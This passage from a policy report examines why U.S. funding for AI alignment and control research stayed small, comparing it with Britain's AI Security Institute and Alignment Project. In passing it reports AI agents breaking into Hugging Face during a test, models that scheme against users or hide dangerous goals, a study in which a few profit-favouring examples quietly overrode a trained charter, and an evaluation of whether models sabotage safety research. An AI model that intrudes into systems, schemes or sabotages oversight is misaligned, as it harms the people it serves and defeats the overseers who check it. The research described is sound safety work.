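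Detail helped large requests much less. The NAIRR task force specified a budget, a management structure and a purchasing schedule, but the pilot receives about 7 percent of the yearly amount the task force proposed. Vagueness also doesn't explain the outcome of Russell's NSF request. He named an agency and an existing program, so Congress only had to choose an amount, but the program closed.

### Authorizing laws carried no money

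Congress authorized large increases for NSF but did not appropriate most of them, so the agency had little new money for any subject. Even full funding of the existing laws would not have guaranteed money for alignment and control research, because none of them set any aside for it. A safety program could also have received money without a law establishing it, as CAISI and the NAIRR pilot did.

### Spending limits and continuing resolutions

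Spending caps were in force for FY2024, and a continuing resolution covered all of FY2025. Money was already short in 2021, when, according to the House Science Committee, NSF's director testified that the agency was funding only half of the worthy research proposed to it. A new safety program would have competed with research that reviewers already wanted to support.

These limits would explain a small program, but not the absence of one. Congress funded the Safety Institute under the FY2024 caps, and it provided $265 million for AI through the reconciliation law while the FY2025 continuing resolution was in force. It could also have started a program in the regular FY2026 bill.

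### The White House asked for less

This explanation does not fit the first two budgets after the July 2023 hearing. In both years, the Biden administration requested more for NSF than Congress provided, although the administration is not known to have proposed a large alignment program.

This explanation fits better from 2025 on, when the Trump administration twice proposed cutting NSF by more than half. Congress rejected the first cut, but the administration also influences what happens to money after Congress appropriates it. The Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their funds. In response, the Senate's draft FY2027 bills include stricter reporting requirements and rules on the timely release of funding opportunities. There is no sign that the administration singled out safety research, but it is exposed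 to the same delays as other fields.

The administration has asked for more money for AI testing than Congress has given, so White House opposition cannot explain why the testing center, CAISI, is so small. The FY2027 request would raise CAISI's budget by $16 million to $27 million, which implies a current budget of about $11 million, while cutting NIST as a whole by 54 percent. The $27 million is $7 million more than the House Science Committee's own CAISI bill would authorize.

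### Priorities moved toward competition with China

Work that could help keep AI under control has received support when officials could present it as serving another goal. The administration justified the CAISI increase partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Of the new money, $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of frontier models and to promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". AI Forge, the NSF and DARPA program with the most work on alignment and control, also has a national security purpose.

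Senators were already thinking about competition with China in 2023. At the July hearing, Hawley asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips. Russell told the subcommittee that people had "slightly overstated" the threat from Chinese AI companies, which were then mostly building copies of American systems. He added that China was probably investing more public money in AI than the United States was.

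Congress has not been hostile to safety research. It funded an office with "safety" in its name for FY2024, and the House Science Committee added interpretability research to its CAISI bill. Congress seems to have ranked safety below competition without treating the two as opposed.

In 2023 and 2024, the gap probably existed mainly because nobody turned the academics' requests into a specific proposal and spending caps left little room for one. Since 2025, priorities have probably mattered more. Congress and the administration found hundreds of millions of dollars for AI in science and defense, so a lack of money or legislative opportunities no longer fully explains the gap.

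### Russell's case for recalls

Some of the gap may not be a failure if large public spending was the wrong way to make AI safer. One argument for this view comes from Russell, who told senators that no government agency could match the money going into AI development, so he wanted mandatory recalls to push companies to spend their own money on safety.

Russell described a few clear rules that would forbid AI systems from, for example, copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. If a system broke a rule, its developer would have to withdraw it until the developer could show that the system would never do so again. A developer that could not show this might go out of business. In December 2023, Russell called additional research by developers "an important side-effect" of such rules.

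The sums support his argument. If a recall rule led Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend on safety an amount equal to 1 percent of their planned 2026 capital spending, the total would be as much as $7.4 billion, or about 85 percent of NSF's budget, and taxpayers would pay only for enforcement.

However, the rule would have several gaps:

- **Unreleased models.** A recall removes a product from the market. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test. Russell also proposed a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers, which could cover such a case.
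- **Copies.** A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot easily withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Russell wanted every copy of such a model to register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down.
- **Hidden problems.** A model with a dangerous goal breaks no rule until it acts. Finding the goal earlier requires better tests, which the government might still have to fund.
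- **Enforcement.** Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that many consumers had ignored recalls, so the government would need real power to enforce them.

Russell compared AI with nuclear power. As he recalled it, regulators once accepted reactor designs that might have a major core accident every 10,000 years, and the standard is now one every 10 million years. He attributed the improvement to scientific understanding of materials and designs. The comparison also supports public funding for research, because governments paid for much of the science behind nuclear reactors.

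In the same answer, he supported letting a new AI agency pay for safety research, so he did not present recalls as a reason to give up on public funding. No recall rule is known to have become law, so Congress has adopted neither of his proposals on a large scale.

### Companies already pay for safety research

AI companies have large safety teams and fund some outside research. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients. They include the California Institute of Technology, for work on detecting biological threats, and Apollo Research, for work on catching AI agents that scheme against their users. If companies will pay for such research, public money might only replace theirs.

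But the amount is small, about half of what NSF awarded in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Companies also have less reason to pay for some kinds of research. A developer gains little from showing that its own safety method is unreliable, and it may not want competitors to learn from its findings.

Bengio said at the hearing that many academics are "not perfect" but useful judges because they have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations. Blumenthal similarly said that the government had to invest in safety research because it could not rely on companies to police themselves. He compared the research with the development of seat belts and air bags.

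### Universities lack access to leading models

Grants are of limited use to researchers who cannot examine the systems that matter. Russell told the senators that he had spent three years negotiating a research agreement with a large social media platform, which then withdrew. An official at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, said Russell was about the tenth person to report the same experience. In his written testimony, Russell (2023) said secrecy at social media companies had made large experiments on their algorithms impossible, and that research access to chatbots was also essential.

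*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) shows how much outside researchers can still do, and what limits them. The study tested a method in which developers train a model on many documents about the values it should have before teaching it to perform tasks. It used publicly downloadable models with up to 110 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about a charter of rules for assigning ships to trade routes. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13 percent. The two versions looked much the same when questioned in a chat, so ordinary conversation would not have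 revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues concluded that public evidence does not show that the method can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI, but warned that their version of it may differ from the one leading companies use. Their study is a good example of independent, published research on a method that companies have reason to defend. It also supports the access objection, because the team could not check its conclusion against the companies' own practice. Public funding would accomplish more if it came with access to models, which CAISI's testing agreements could allow.

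### Safety money can also advance capabilities

Research meant to make AI safer sometimes makes it more useful, which can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Russell listed as a safety direction, also helped turn language models into popular products. Bengio warned the senators that researchers who use AI to build countermeasures must be careful not to "create the problem that we're trying to solve". He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, as they have for medicine.

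The risk of making models more capable is a reason to choose projects carefully. Building frontier laboratories, as Bengio later proposed, carries much more of this risk than a study that finds a weakness in a safety method, which does little to advance capabilities.

Public grants also train researchers by paying doctoral students and bringing in people from other fields, while companies mostly hire people who already have the skills. Some of those students will later join companies, so industry would get part of the benefit, but the number of people able to do the work would still grow.

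### Britain's budget and alignment grants

Britain funds this research through its AI Security Institute, the counterpart of CAISI. The institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. Research plans from DSIT, the British science and technology department, give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total.

On October 24, 2026, the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put this at $161 million and linked it to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. At that exchange rate, even the original £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times the most Congress has allowed CAISI, though Britain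 has only about a fifth of America's population.

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers for the kind of work Bengio and Russell wanted. The UK government launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from public and private funders. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million), more than three times NSF's first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants.

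The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and 60 received funding, a success rate of about 7.5 percent. The House Science Committee puts NSF's rate for competitive awards at 18 percent.

These figures also roughly indicate how much money the field could use. The average grant was about £450,000. At that rate, funding the whole shortlist would have cost £45 million ($61 million), and funding all 800 applications about $480 million. A larger program would attract more applicants, but these sums are far below the billions that spending parity would require. The first round supports the case for a much larger American grant program, but not one on the scale of Bengio's request.

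Several grants went to people who had asked Congress for money or could have applied to NSF. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is using its grant to develop an AI system that is safe by design. One part proposes hypotheses, and another part checks them and is trained to have as little drive to act on its own as possible. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI. Researchers at Stanford are working on a more predictable way to train models, and their project overlaps with capabilities research because they will also test whether a related change makes training faster.

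Britain has other public programs too:

- The institute's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for AI security research, according to the UK government.
- A separate research agency, ARIA, has a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI, which Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes. It uses AI and mathematical proof to make critical computer systems more secure, which is close to the formal methods Russell recommended.

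### Results so far

The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, hired over 100 technical staff and obtained access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report. Its free testing software, Inspect, is used internationally.

UK AISI staff also do their own alignment research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. When asked to distinguish the tests from real use, the models did little better than chance, which makes it less likely that they behaved well only because they recognized a test. The paper cautions that the tests might still miss a model that sabotages work only when confident it won't be caught.

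It is too early to judge the grants, most of which are less than a year old. One early result, a study by Baines and colleagues that the Alignment Project helped fund, found a problem with an existing method but did not provide a replacement.

The program also has weaknesses. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. The institute tests models from some of these companies, so it has to protect its independence from them. The program's future is uncertain too. The institute first said applications for a second round would open in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

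### How far the British experience transfers

In Britain, the Treasury settles departments' budgets in a spending review, and each department then asks Parliament for the money, as DSIT's budget memorandum for 2026/27 describes. The governing party normally controls the House of Commons, which almost never changes the amounts. Ministers can therefore choose a program, set its budget for several years and be confident that Parliament will approve it. After the summer's security incidents, the British government decided on extra funding within about three months. Members of Congress responded to the same incidents with bills that have not passed.

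An American president cannot expand research funding without Congress. But the separation of powers also protects research, as when Congress rejected the administration's proposed NSF cut for FY2026. A British government with a majority could cut its safety institute almost as easily as it expanded it, and the budget figures through 2029/30 are only plans.

The United States could adopt the design of Britain's grants more easily than its budget process. The Alignment Project combines public and private money, gives researchers computing credits and pairs them with government experts. NSF has already accepted private money for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and CAISI has agreements with developers. The two agencies could run a similar program without a new authorizing law, but NSF would have to divert money from other research to fund its share unless Congress appropriated more.
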